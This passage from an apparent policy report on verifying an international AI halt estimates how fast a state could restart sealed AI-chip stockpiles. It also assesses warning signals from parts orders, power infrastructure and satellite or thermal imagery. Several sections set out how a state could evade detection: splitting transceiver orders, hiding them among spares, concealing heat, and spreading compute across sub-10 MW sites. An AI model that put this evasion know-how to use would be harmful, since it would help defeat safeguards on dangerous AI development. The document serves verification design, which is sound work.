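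The last step is to start the job and keep it running. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of machines break every week in a cluster with the newest hardware. For 12,500 servers that would be more than 50 a day, so the training software has to restart automatically after each failure. Transferring chips to a new user can take time even when they are already running. The SpaceX prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), allowed two months for Anthropic's rented capacity at the Colossus sites to reach its full level. That delay may be due as much to commercial terms as to engineering, and a state that restarted its own chips with its own staff would not need to transfer them to a customer.

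The owner could start useful work before reaching the target capacity. Imbue trained on 100 to 200 machines while it repaired the rest, and xAI started with about 32,000 of its 100,000 chips.

### The critical path

Adding up all the steps would overstate the restart time, because some of them run in parallel. The restart can go no faster than its longest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call the critical path. For a warehoused stock:

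restart time = the longer of (hall, first delivery) + racks + burn-in + software + job start

If the hall takes 61 days to prepare and the first delivery takes 3, the delivery can slip by 58 days without delaying the restart, so extra lorries would save no time. Each day lost on the hall delays the restart by a day.

The estimates below use two sets of assumptions. In the low case, the stock consists of 40,000 newer chips, with enough extra chips to replace failures, and a practised crew works around the clock. In the high case, it consists of 100,000 H100s with no extra chips, and the work goes at an ordinary pace. In both cases, the owner has every spare part on hand.

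| Step | Low (days) | High (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power up and check an existing hall, including its cooling | 3 | 21 | Low assumed; high from Giga Energy |
| Provide a hall where none exists | 61 | 730 | Low inferred from Colossus; high from the two-year US estimate |
| Deliver and inspect the first chips | 3 | 21 | Assumed |
| Repair failed servers | 0 | 30 | Low assumes extra chips; high uses Imbue's fault rates and 150 repairs a day |
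| Refit removed parts | 8 | 42 | Assumed crew of 100, at 5 or 10 minutes per link |
| Install racks, cooling loops and network | 23 | 195 | Fastest Colossus 2 pace; Abilene pace |
| Burn-in | 2 | 7 | SF Compute; RDP |
| Cluster software | 1 | 7 | Low assumed; high from RackN |
| Start the large job | 1 | 7 | Assumed |

The last three steps together take 4 days in the low case and 21 in the high case, and they apply to every form of storage.

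| Storage arrangement | Critical path, low | Critical path, high | Restart time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | 3 + 4 | 21 + 30 + 21 | 7–72 days |
| Stripped in place | 8 + 4 | 42 + 30 + 21 | 12–93 days |
| Warehoused, hall ready | 3 + 23 + 4 | 21 + 195 + 21 | 30–237 days |
| Warehoused, no hall | 61 + 23 + 4 | 730 + 195 + 21 | 88–946 days |

For the stocks that stay in place, the high case adds 30 days of repairs to the total time. For a stripped stock, it also assumes that cooling parts are missing, so nobody can switch on a server to look for faults until the refit is finished. For the warehoused stocks, repairs run alongside installation and add no time. The estimate for warehoused stocks probably counts some testing twice, because the Colossus and Abilene times already include it.

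These numbers are rough, and the low ones are less certain than they look. Nobody has restarted a sealed cluster of this size, so the 7-day figure is based mostly on assumptions. 88 days would be faster than any build described here, but that figure is for a cluster about a third the size of the first one at Colossus 2, and it assumes that xAI started work on 3 May 2024. If the building took 142 days, as it seems to have at Colossus 2, the low figure would rise to 169 days.

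### What a single missing item adds

For a stockpile sealed in place, losing the power supply would cause the longest delay. If the utility has given the connection to another customer, the owner has to bring in generators or wait for a new grid connection. xAI needed about 61 days to equip an empty factory with power and cooling, so a restart that would have taken 7 days could take 65. Waiting for the grid could take far longer.

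If the owner keeps the parts, stripping the racks adds only 5 days to the restart time in the low case and 21 in the high case, all of it labour. If the owner can't get at the parts, the refit cannot begin until replacements arrive, and each week of delivery time adds about a week to the restart. A rule that requires the owner to remove parts but doesn't say who holds them would therefore add very little warning time.

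If the chips are in a warehouse and a hall is ready for them, the restart time depends most on whether that hall is usable. If it isn't, for example because its cooling was designed for racks that draw much less power, the owner is in the same position as one with no hall, and the range rises from 30–237 days to 88–946 days. For an owner who never had a hall, the restart time depends most on the source of power. The gap between the 13-month and 25-month US averages suggests that relying on the grid adds about a year.

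### Money, emergency powers and early work

Spending more on crews would shorten installation more than any other step. Epoch AI's satellite images suggest that xAI added another 220,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 in about 70 days in the spring of 2026, or 44 racks a day. This estimate is less certain than the company's own figures because the images show cooling and power equipment, not running chips. At that pace, installing 550 racks would take 13 days, and the low estimate for a stock with a hall ready would fall from 30 days to 20. Extra staff would do little to shorten the final 4 days of tests and software, because the length of a 48-hour test is fixed.

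Money does less to speed up construction. Abilene had thousands of workers on site day and night, and its first buildings still took a year. Prefabricated halls may be faster. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's blog post, describes factory-built modules of about one megawatt that a buyer can deploy in as little as three months. But a stock of 100,000 H100s would need at least 130 of these modules, and the three months applies only if a factory is ready to supply them.

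Emergency powers can remove delays caused by rules and queues. Abilene received its initial permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the US Defense Production Act lets the government give chosen customers priority for scarce parts, although they warn that using it for data centres could go wrong. If emergency powers cut a grid project from 24 months to 13, the average for sites with their own power, the high estimate for a stock without a hall would fall from 946 days to about 610.

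A government could save much more time by taking over a working data centre. The stockpile's owner would have to clear out the existing servers and might have to rebuild the cooling, but it would then have a hall and could restart the chips in 30 to 237 days. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to count every building in the country with enough power, even if the stockpile's owner has no hall.

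A state that secretly builds a hall for its stored chips before breaking the seals shortens the time between breaking them and running the chips. Its total restart time stays the same, because that is counted from the first preparation. In the low case without a hall, the chips can stay sealed for the first 58 of the 88 days, and only the last 30 days of work have to happen in the open. In the high case, more than 700 of the 946 days could pass before the state broke a seal.

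A hall that the state built for lawful use, before it considered breakout, shortens the restart and would look the same from outside as one built for breakout. If the chips are sealed in place, the state can do little in advance except train a crew and collect spare parts. The crew could practise on the chips that the agreement still allows to run. Nearly all of the 7 to 72 days would then come after the seal is broken.

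## Orders for transceivers, cooling equipment and spare parts

An owner that has complete racks and a store of spares can restart its chips without buying anything, so a government that watched only trade would get no warning. Orders can give warning when parts have worn out, gone missing or been removed by the parties. Even then, they are useful only if other states can distinguish them from the other purchases that data-centre builders make.

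### What a restart would have to buy

The table covers the same two stocks as before. It assumes that the owner replaces the boards in a tenth of its servers, the share that failed to boot at Imbue, and needs a full set of every other part.

| Part | What it does | 100,000 H100s | 40,000 newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | Turn electrical signals into light and back | 360,000 | 145,000 |
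| Switches | Direct data between servers | 3,900–7,800 | 1,600–3,100 |
| Network cables | Carry the signals between servers and switches | 300,000 | 120,000 |
| Coolant distribution units | Pump coolant through the racks and pass its heat to the building's water | 66 | 37 |
| Chillers (assuming 2 MW each) | Cool the building's water and release the heat outdoors | 75 | 42 |
| Rack power units | Share out the hall's power among the servers | 10,600 | Built into the racks |
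| Replacement boards | Hold the chips and connect them to the rest of the server | For 1,250 servers | 1,000 trays |

The transceiver count comes from NVIDIA's *Major Components*, a parts list for a standard cluster of 127 servers with 1,016 H100s. Two layers of switches connect the chips using 2,044 transceivers, or about two per chip. Every link needs a transceiver at both ends, but one transceiver can serve two links, so each layer of switches adds roughly one transceiver per chip. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* uses three layers for larger clusters, which makes three per chip. A separate storage network adds another 0.6 per chip. The SuperPOD design uses 320 switches for about 4,096 chips, the same number Imbue installed for its 4,088.

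Other network designs would need more or fewer transceivers. Patel and Nishball (2024) point out in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches of that generation can fully connect at most 65,536 H100s in three layers. A fourth layer would raise the total to about 460,000 transceivers. If the owner put the first layer of switches in the same racks as the chips, it could use copper cables there and would need only about 260,000 transceivers. Using switches with 128 ports instead of 64 would halve the number of switches. The B200 edition of NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists the same number of transceivers per server as the H100 edition, so the table uses the same ratio for the newer stock.

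Cooling is simpler to work out, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Patel and Nishball estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW, including their servers and network. NVIDIA allows 1.2 MW for eight racks of GB200s, or about 83 MW for 40,000 chips. One Vertiv coolant distribution unit handles 2.3 MW (Tarre, 2026, *Vertiv launches liquid cooling gear for AI data centres*), and a competing model handles 2.5 MW (Millares, 2026, *Motivair by Schneider Electric Debuts 2.5MW CDU for AI Factories*). The numbers in the table are a little high because fans remove some of the heat from GB200 racks, but a real hall would also have backup units.

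Unlike most spare parts, replacement boards carry AI chips. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide lists four chips on each compute tray of a GB200 rack, so an order for 1,000 trays is also an order for 4,000 AI chips. Any agreement that controlled chip production would already cover such an order. The owner would do better to take working trays from other stored racks.

### How the order compares with world output

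Manufacturers shipped almost 20 million fast transceivers (400 gigabits per second or more) in the first three months of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom optical component revenue doubles to $7.7 billion in 1Q26* (2026). That is about 220,000 a day, so the order of transceivers for 100,000 H100s is less than two days of world output.

The order is just as small compared with the market for the newest types alone. DQIndia's *AI data centers ignite laser shortage wave* reports that the research firm TrendForce forecast nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 gigabits or more for 2026, up from 24 million in 2025. An order for 360,000 would be about 0.6% of the 2026 forecast.

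Coolant distribution units are large machines that manufacturers sell in much smaller numbers, but an order for a restart would not stand out either, because it would look like an order for one more medium-sized data centre. The newer stock would need 37 units. OpenAI's site at Abilene, which has about ten times the target capacity, would need about 370 at the same ratio of units to capacity.

### Lead times and suppliers

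The long waiting times of 2026 may not guarantee early warning. Lasers are the scarcest component of a transceiver, and Lumentum, a leading American manufacturer, has sold all it can make until early 2029 (Holloway, 2026, *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*). 张, in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%*, reports that Lumentum cannot meet about 70% of near-term demand for some products, and that a new production line takes three to five years.

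Most other reports also describe shortages. Several companies interviewed at a Shenzhen trade fair in September 2026 had orders booked into 2027 (李, *直击光博会*, 2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* puts the shortfall in fast optical parts at about 30%. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) gives lead times of 12 to 15 months, up from about three, for the optical equipment that telecoms operators use between sites. Shortages and lead times can change quickly. LightCounting analysts had expected transceiver shortages to ease by mid-2026, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*.

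Cooling equipment is also slow to arrive. In Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*, the head of the manufacturer LiquidStack said that demand for coolant distribution units was four to five times supply and that some competitors took a year to deliver. LiquidStack had just doubled its capacity, so its head had a commercial reason to say this. But McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* also finds lead times above 50 weeks for some critical equipment, and Data Center Frontier's *Vertiv’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2026) reports that Vertiv had $15 billion of unfilled orders.

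However, these are waiting times for commercial customers, and a government can demand to be supplied first. Chinese companies hold 56% of the world transceiver market according to Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, or two thirds of supply according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*. At the lower share, they make 360,000 transceivers in about three days. Even if half of their output came from factories abroad, China's government could get the whole order within a week by requisitioning the output of factories in China.

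The United States could not do this as easily, because two of the three largest transceiver suppliers in 2025, Innolight and Eoptolink, are Chinese. The third, Coherent, is American. Innolight alone accounted for more than $5 billion of that year's sales, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom optical component revenue surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026). Coherent and two other American firms, Lumentum and Applied Optoelectronics, are expanding (TrendForce, 2026). The US government could still take transceivers out of working American data centres, which hold millions of them.

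China and the United States depend on each other for some components. A technician quoted by 李 considers Chinese firms strong at assembling transceivers but weaker in the signal-processing chips inside them, where Broadcom and Marvell have more experience. These two American suppliers might notice a jump in Chinese demand for the chips, but they sell them in bulk to transceiver makers and would not know which data centre the finished transceivers went to.

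### Ways to notice an order

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the narrow supply chain for chips as one reason to track them instead of searching for secret data centres. A sealed stockpile weakens this advantage because its chips have already left the factory. The parties would have to watch other parts, which many more companies make and every data centre uses.

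Suppliers are the obvious first source of information because they know who is buying. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, describes a $120 million order for NVIDIA chips that was large enough to require NVIDIA staff to inspect the site. The transceivers for 100,000 H100s would cost about the same, roughly $140 million at $385 each. That price is the $7.7 billion of sales in early 2026 divided by 20 million units, although those sales include some slower parts. A transceiver maker with a similar rule would look into the order if one customer placed it all at once. However, the inspection does not seem to have stopped the smugglers, since Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled.

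An inspectorate could compare each buyer's purchases of parts with the halls it has declared, because a mismatch between records can reveal more than any single order. Similar mismatches have been reported for chips. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, while NVIDIA counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips through a front company that, according to the indictment, did not have the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying.

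Customs data would help less. International tariff codes group transceivers with routers, switches and other communications equipment, so a country's import total would not show how many transceivers it had bought. Records of individual shipments name the buyer and seller, but the named buyer may be a front company. Bank payment records have the same problem. An export licence records the buyer and intended use, but only for goods that need one, so the parties would have to add transceivers and coolant units to their control lists.

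Employees may be the best source, because a purchasing manager knows which building the parts are for. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, including claims about chip production, but Baker and colleagues are less sure, as described earlier.

A government that notices something suspicious may also keep it to itself. In the Supermicro case, the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. Unless the department had told them, other parties to an agreement would have had no warning until the indictment.

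### The procurement channel in the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers dealt with a similar problem by requiring approval for purchases. Under Annex IV of the deal and UN Security Council Resolution 2231, Iran could import listed nuclear goods, and "dual-use" goods with both civil and nuclear uses, only through a dedicated procurement channel. The exporting state sent a proposal to the Security Council, and a working group of the deal's members reviewed it, normally within 20 working days and at most 30. The IAEA could then visit the places where Iran planned to use the nuclear goods, and the exporting state could check on the dual-use goods.

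The main benefit was that nobody had to prove what a purchase was for, because any listed item that arrived outside the channel was a breach, even if its buyer had an innocent use for it. For stored chips, a rule like this would make an undeclared parts order a clear breach instead of an ambiguous sign, and breakout time would be counted from the order instead of from the breaking of the seal.

Iran rarely used the channel, which handled fewer than 50 proposals in its first three years, most of which were approved. The low number is hard to interpret because many sellers and banks avoided Iran for fear of US sanctions. Germany's domestic intelligence service reported a marked fall in Iranian attempts to buy goods for the nuclear programme after the deal took effect, while purchases for missiles continued. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the channel ended when UN sanctions returned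 in September 2025.

The procurement channel in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal probably reduced illicit buying, but it was never tested as a warning of breakout. When Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, it did so openly, with centrifuges it had built itself. A state that makes its own transceivers could likewise bypass an import channel, so a channel for chip parts would have to cover domestic sales too.

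The channel would also have far more work to do. At the pace of early 2026, manufacturers ship about 80 million fast transceivers a year. Even if the channel reviewed only orders of 10,000 or more, it could receive up to 8,000 applications a year. A cheating state could also avoid review by splitting 360,000 transceivers into 37 orders, each just below the threshold.

### What trade monitoring misses

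The smuggling of AI chips into China is the closest available test of how well governments track this kind of trade. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Even the low figure is nearly three times the target capacity used here.

One of the two calculations combined in the estimate starts from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to lawful buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The result is a median of about 530,000.

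The other calculation starts from the grey market inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (204 to 12,000) and adds an allowance for buyers who bring in chips without a dealer, which gives about 700,000 chips. A simulation draws random values for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and combines the results of the two calculations, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips.

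The least reliable number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10–80% and a footnote gives 10–60%, so both are best treated as approximate. The two calculations roughly agree, though, and an earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, was 452,000.

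Even 25% is too high an estimate for warning time, because it includes smuggling discovered long after the chips had arrived. The chips were also the most tightly controlled products in the industry, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, while transceivers are cheaper, smaller and much less closely watched. On the other hand, the US government was trying to stop this trade largely alone, and the buyers broke no Chinese law by trading the chips. Under an agreement that both countries wanted to keep, each would police its own companies.

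### How a buyer could hide the order

Splitting the order has become easier. The largest cloud companies used to buy optical parts from two or three suppliers and now use five to seven, according to IEEE ComSoc. An order for 360,000 transceivers split among six suppliers comes to 60,000 each. Splitting also gives other states more chances to discover a purchase. If each purchase had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. But each discovery would reveal only an order for 60,000 transceivers, which is not an unusual size.

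Transceivers for a stockpile could be hidden more easily among spares ordered for a lawful data centre. Patel and Nishball estimate that a link with the double transceivers used here lasts four years on average before it fails. If each failure uses up one of the link's two transceivers, a data centre replaces about an eighth of its transceivers every year. A lawful site the size of Abilene would have about 1.5 million transceivers and need about 180,000 spares a year. Its operator could collect enough for 40,000 newer chips in two years by ordering 40% more spares than the site needed. An inspector would have to count the failed units to notice the excess.

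The safest way for a state to hide these purchases is to make them before the agreement exists. Parts bought then would still be compatible with the stored chips. Each transceiver is about the size of a finger, so 360,000 would probably fit in a few shipping containers. Coolant distribution units are harder to hide because each is at least as big as a cabinet, but the state could install them in an ordinary data centre and move them when needed.

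Transceivers may also become a less important purchase as manufacturers build optical parts into switches. Cignal AI expects these built-in parts to grow from a modest start in 2026 to tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. For chips sealed after that change, inspectors would have to pay more attention to orders for whole switches.

### What happens to the market after a halt

Most of the orders that could hide a restart come from the boom in data-centre construction. A broad halt to AI development would end that boom and make restart orders easier to spot, especially if little equipment kept running. The table assumes that 120 million fast transceivers exist when the halt begins, roughly the combined output of 2025 and 2026, and that an eighth of those in use need replacing each year.

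| Market (illustrative) | Sales per year | Share taken by an order for 360,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the pace of early 2026 | 80 million | 0.5% |
| No growth, all existing equipment in use | 15 million | 2.4% |
| No growth, nine tenths of equipment switched off | 1.5 million | 24% |

A ban on new data centres would not be enough to make an order of parts for restarting the stockpile stand out, because orders of replacement parts for existing data centres would still hide it fairly well. The order would be noticeable only if most existing equipment were switched off too, as it would be if there were a large stockpile.

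A halt that switched off nine tenths of the equipment would leave more than 100 million used transceivers idle. A state that wanted 360,000 could take them from its own closed data centres without ordering any from a manufacturer. Factory orders would therefore be a good indicator of a restart only if the parties also counted or destroyed the surplus parts.

A halt would also shorten delivery times. In 2026 an ordinary buyer might wait months for transceivers, but after a halt factories would have idle production lines and unsold stock. An order of parts for the stockpile would be easier to notice, but the parts would arrive sooner, leaving less time to act.

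### A range for lead, detection delay and false alarms

These estimates are for a stockpile that was stripped in place and whose owner has to buy the missing parts. The warning time is the delivery time plus the 12 to 93 days of work that remain once the parts arrive.

| | Market of 2026 | Deep halt, with suppliers reporting orders |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | 7–365 days | 7–90 days |
| Lead before target capacity | 19–458 days | 19–183 days |
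| Detection delay | 90–365 days, if anyone notices | 30–90 days |
| Ordinary years with a similar order | Nearly all | 5–20% |

The 7-day delivery time assumes that a government requisitions factory output, and the 365-day figure is the wait that LiquidStack's head reported for some coolant units. The 90-day delivery time after a halt, both ranges for the detection delay, and the 5–20% range are assumptions. Monthly reports from suppliers would allow a detection delay of about 30 days, and quarterly reports about 90 days.

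In 2026, other states can learn almost nothing from a large order by the United States or China, because both countries place many such orders every year. An order placed after a deep halt would be more informative. Suppose that the chance of a breakout in any year is 2%, and that only half of all breakouts involve a visible order, because a careful state would already have the parts or take them from closed sites. Other states that saw an order would then raise their estimate of that chance to between 5% and 17%, which might justify an extra inspection.

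If the parties needed 30 days to assess the order, they would have about 120 days of warning under the most favourable figures after a halt. If delivery took 7 days and the crew was practised, the chips would reach target capacity on day 19, at least 11 days before the parties finished assessing the order.

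## Power connections, construction and workers

The parts needed for a restart are small and look like the parts everyone else uses. Other states are much more likely to notice a power supply for 100,000 chips, which stands outdoors and can take years to build. But they will see it being built only if the stockpile's owner doesn't already have one.

### How much electricity the chips need

The formula below follows Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

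total power = number of chips × power per chip × peak overhead

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by its server and network. The peak overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI sets this overhead at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better evidence about a site.

The 150 MW given earlier for 100,000 H100s is 1.5 kW per chip. The chip itself uses about 0.7 kW of that, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser's *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). The 83 MW for 40,000 GB200s is only 0.83 kW per H100-equivalent. Chinese chips need more power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, or 2.1 kW each.

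| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | H100s | GB200s | Huawei Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18–21 MW | 10–12 MW | 25–29 MW |
| 100,000 | 180–210 MW | 100–117 MW | 250–290 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 1,800–2,100 MW | 1,000–1,170 MW | 2,500–2,900 MW |

These figures are calculated, not measured. The first column may be somewhat high, since xAI's first 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW before cooling. Later chips will need less power for the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site with 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, which would be 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent, about half the figure for GB200s.

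### Lines, substations and turbines

A load of 100 MW normally needs a high-voltage line and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the building can use. At the first Colossus site, a new substation had added 142 MW to the original 8 MW by May 2025. xAI then asked for 150 MW more, which required a third substation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

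Large transformers are among the slowest items to obtain. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that buyers now wait over two years, up from about six months in 2022. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey that found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the largest, which connect power plants to the grid. Analysts quoted in *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (ESS News, 2026) put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Manufacturers build most transformers to order, and only one US mill produces the special steel that the large ones need.

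Waiting for a grid connection can add to the warning time. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says a connection can take years in some parts of the United States, even though the country is among the fastest in the world at supplying power to new sites.

An order for a transformer could therefore be the earliest sign of a new hall, but it would be a weak one, because orders with no obvious purpose are normal in this market. Global Data Center Hub reports that developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

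A state in a hurry would also not have to wait its turn for grid equipment. Yury Dvorkin, a Johns Hopkins researcher quoted by Tuddenham, expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the highest premium, and a government could requisition what it needed. It could also move transformers from a closed data centre, although the largest weigh hundreds of tonnes and travel slowly on special trailers. A broad halt to AI development would probably shorten the wait for all buyers, because data centres could account for up to two thirds of the expected US shortfall in this equipment.

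On-site turbines avoid the grid, as they did at Colossus, but they are easy to count from above. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines in Memphis, but a flight commissioned by local critics photographed 35 on 31 March 2025, about 250 days after training began there. Nobody has published the date on which the sixteenth turbine arrived, so the real detection delay may have been shorter. Detection could take longer elsewhere, because this site was in an American city and was one of the most closely watched data centres in the world.

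### What satellites show before a site opens

The stages of construction are visible from space: cleared ground, foundations, a steel frame, a roof, wall panels, and finally cooling equipment and substations. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres wide, show cleared land and new buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts have to buy images with pixels of 30 cm or less.

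Epoch AI identifies an AI data centre by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Substations are harder to recognise in China, where a building often covers them. All three features tend to appear late, and until then the site looks much like a warehouse under construction. At Colossus 2, about 200 MW of cooling was in place only 58 days before the first cluster came online.

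The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates shows both the strength and the weakness of these images. Its developer, Khazna, announced the project on 15 October 2024. The Federation of American Scientists found two fenced construction yards on the site in an image from 3 May, 165 days earlier, but an analyst who saw them then would have had no particular reason to expect a data centre. Later images were more useful because they could be checked against the developer's claims. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August.

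Analysts can therefore follow a known project well, but finding an unknown one is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. That figure is a poor measure of what governments could find. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and has a small budget compared with an intelligence agency's, but it usually starts from news reports, company announcements and permits, which a secret project would avoid. It has also found some sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft buildings that its staff came across while looking for one of Meta's.

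### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

The size of the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Epoch AI measures the fans and units in an image, estimates the capacity of each unit from hundreds of product specifications, and calculates:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow given in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. That is about 30 MW per tower, so a hall for 100,000 H100s would need five or six towers.

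The method is sometimes less accurate. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, though it had tuned the model partly on the same data. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Abilene site, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

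Mistakes about the type of cooling are more serious. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

Analysts then need to know the chip model to convert power into computing capacity. A hall that supplies 100 MW to its servers could run Huawei chips equivalent to about 48,000 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to about 120,000. This should be less of a problem for a declared stockpile, because inspectors will have recorded the models before sealing the chips.

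### Heat from a site that is running

Ordinary images show construction better than operation. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the only visible activity at a finished data centre may be parked vehicles, which suggest little more than that staff are present. However, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists one of the Huawei buildings in Inner Mongolia as operational partly because an image from August 2026 shows coloured smears over some of the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning.

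Thermal cameras are a more direct method. Scher and Thiergart suggest using them to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one with 3.5-metre pixels that shows which substations and cooling systems were under load at a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that heat often reveals the opening of a data centre days or weeks before the public announcement.

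The nearest precedents for a restart come from other industries. ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia* quotes SatVu as saying it imaged a Cuban refinery in operation before anyone publicly acknowledged the restart. SatVu's *High res high confidence real world thermal intelligence* describes a series of images showing a French steel plant stopping and restarting.

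These examples all come from SatVu, which sells the images and chose cases that worked, and it gives no rate of misses or false alarms. Detecting activity before a press release is also a low standard, since a company can announce an opening whenever it likes. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so surveying China once would take about 600,000 scenes. Thermal imaging at this resolution suits checking a list of known halls, which the parties to a storage agreement would have.

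A state could also try to hide the heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions underground sites, data centres inside power plants, and pumping the heat into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They find that satellites would probably miss its heat except in shallow, calm water, but might see its construction. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables, and other states can track them. Teague and colleagues consider disguised or underground sites on land a more likely form of evasion.

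### How small a site can be and still be found

MIRI expects large sites to be easy to find and small ones to be hard. Its notes on the website If Anyone Builds It cite the physical footprint and power draw of the largest sites, but its estimates are expert judgements, not test results. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and describes what would be visible at each size.

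| H100-equivalents | MIRI's judgement | Cooling visible outside, from Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Large plant, hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container |

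Koopmanschap and Barten base their dividing line of 10,000 H100-equivalents mainly on one experiment, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the experiment provides little evidence about sites between 3 and 10 MW. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn that if a state actively conceals its sites, others can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

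Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. In 2023 the world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. There were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about 0.1 MW.

The limit is on power, so the computing capacity that fits under it will grow as chips improve. Ten megawatts could run about 6,700 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to about 12,000 H100s. At the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, it could run the equivalent of 23,000 H100s. A state with GB200s could reach the target capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents with nine sites of just under 10 MW each, if it could train across all nine. With the 2028 chips it would need five.

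### Halls that already have power

Construction gives no warning if the owner already has a hall with a working power connection. Most stored chips will have run in such a hall before the agreement. Unless the parties dismantle it or somebody else takes over its power supply, the owner can restart the chips there without building a new power line, substation or chiller. The same is true of a hall powered for permitted work, or one kept ready in case the agreement ends.

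The only remaining signs are changes in electricity use and heat, which mostly appear when the chips start. The full load first appears at burn-in, 4 days before target capacity in the low case and 21 days before in the high case. An owner that tests the hall with load banks would produce the same load and heat earlier, up to 72 days before target capacity for a stock sealed in place. But careful owners test idle halls regularly, so other states would also see this load and heat in years with no restart.

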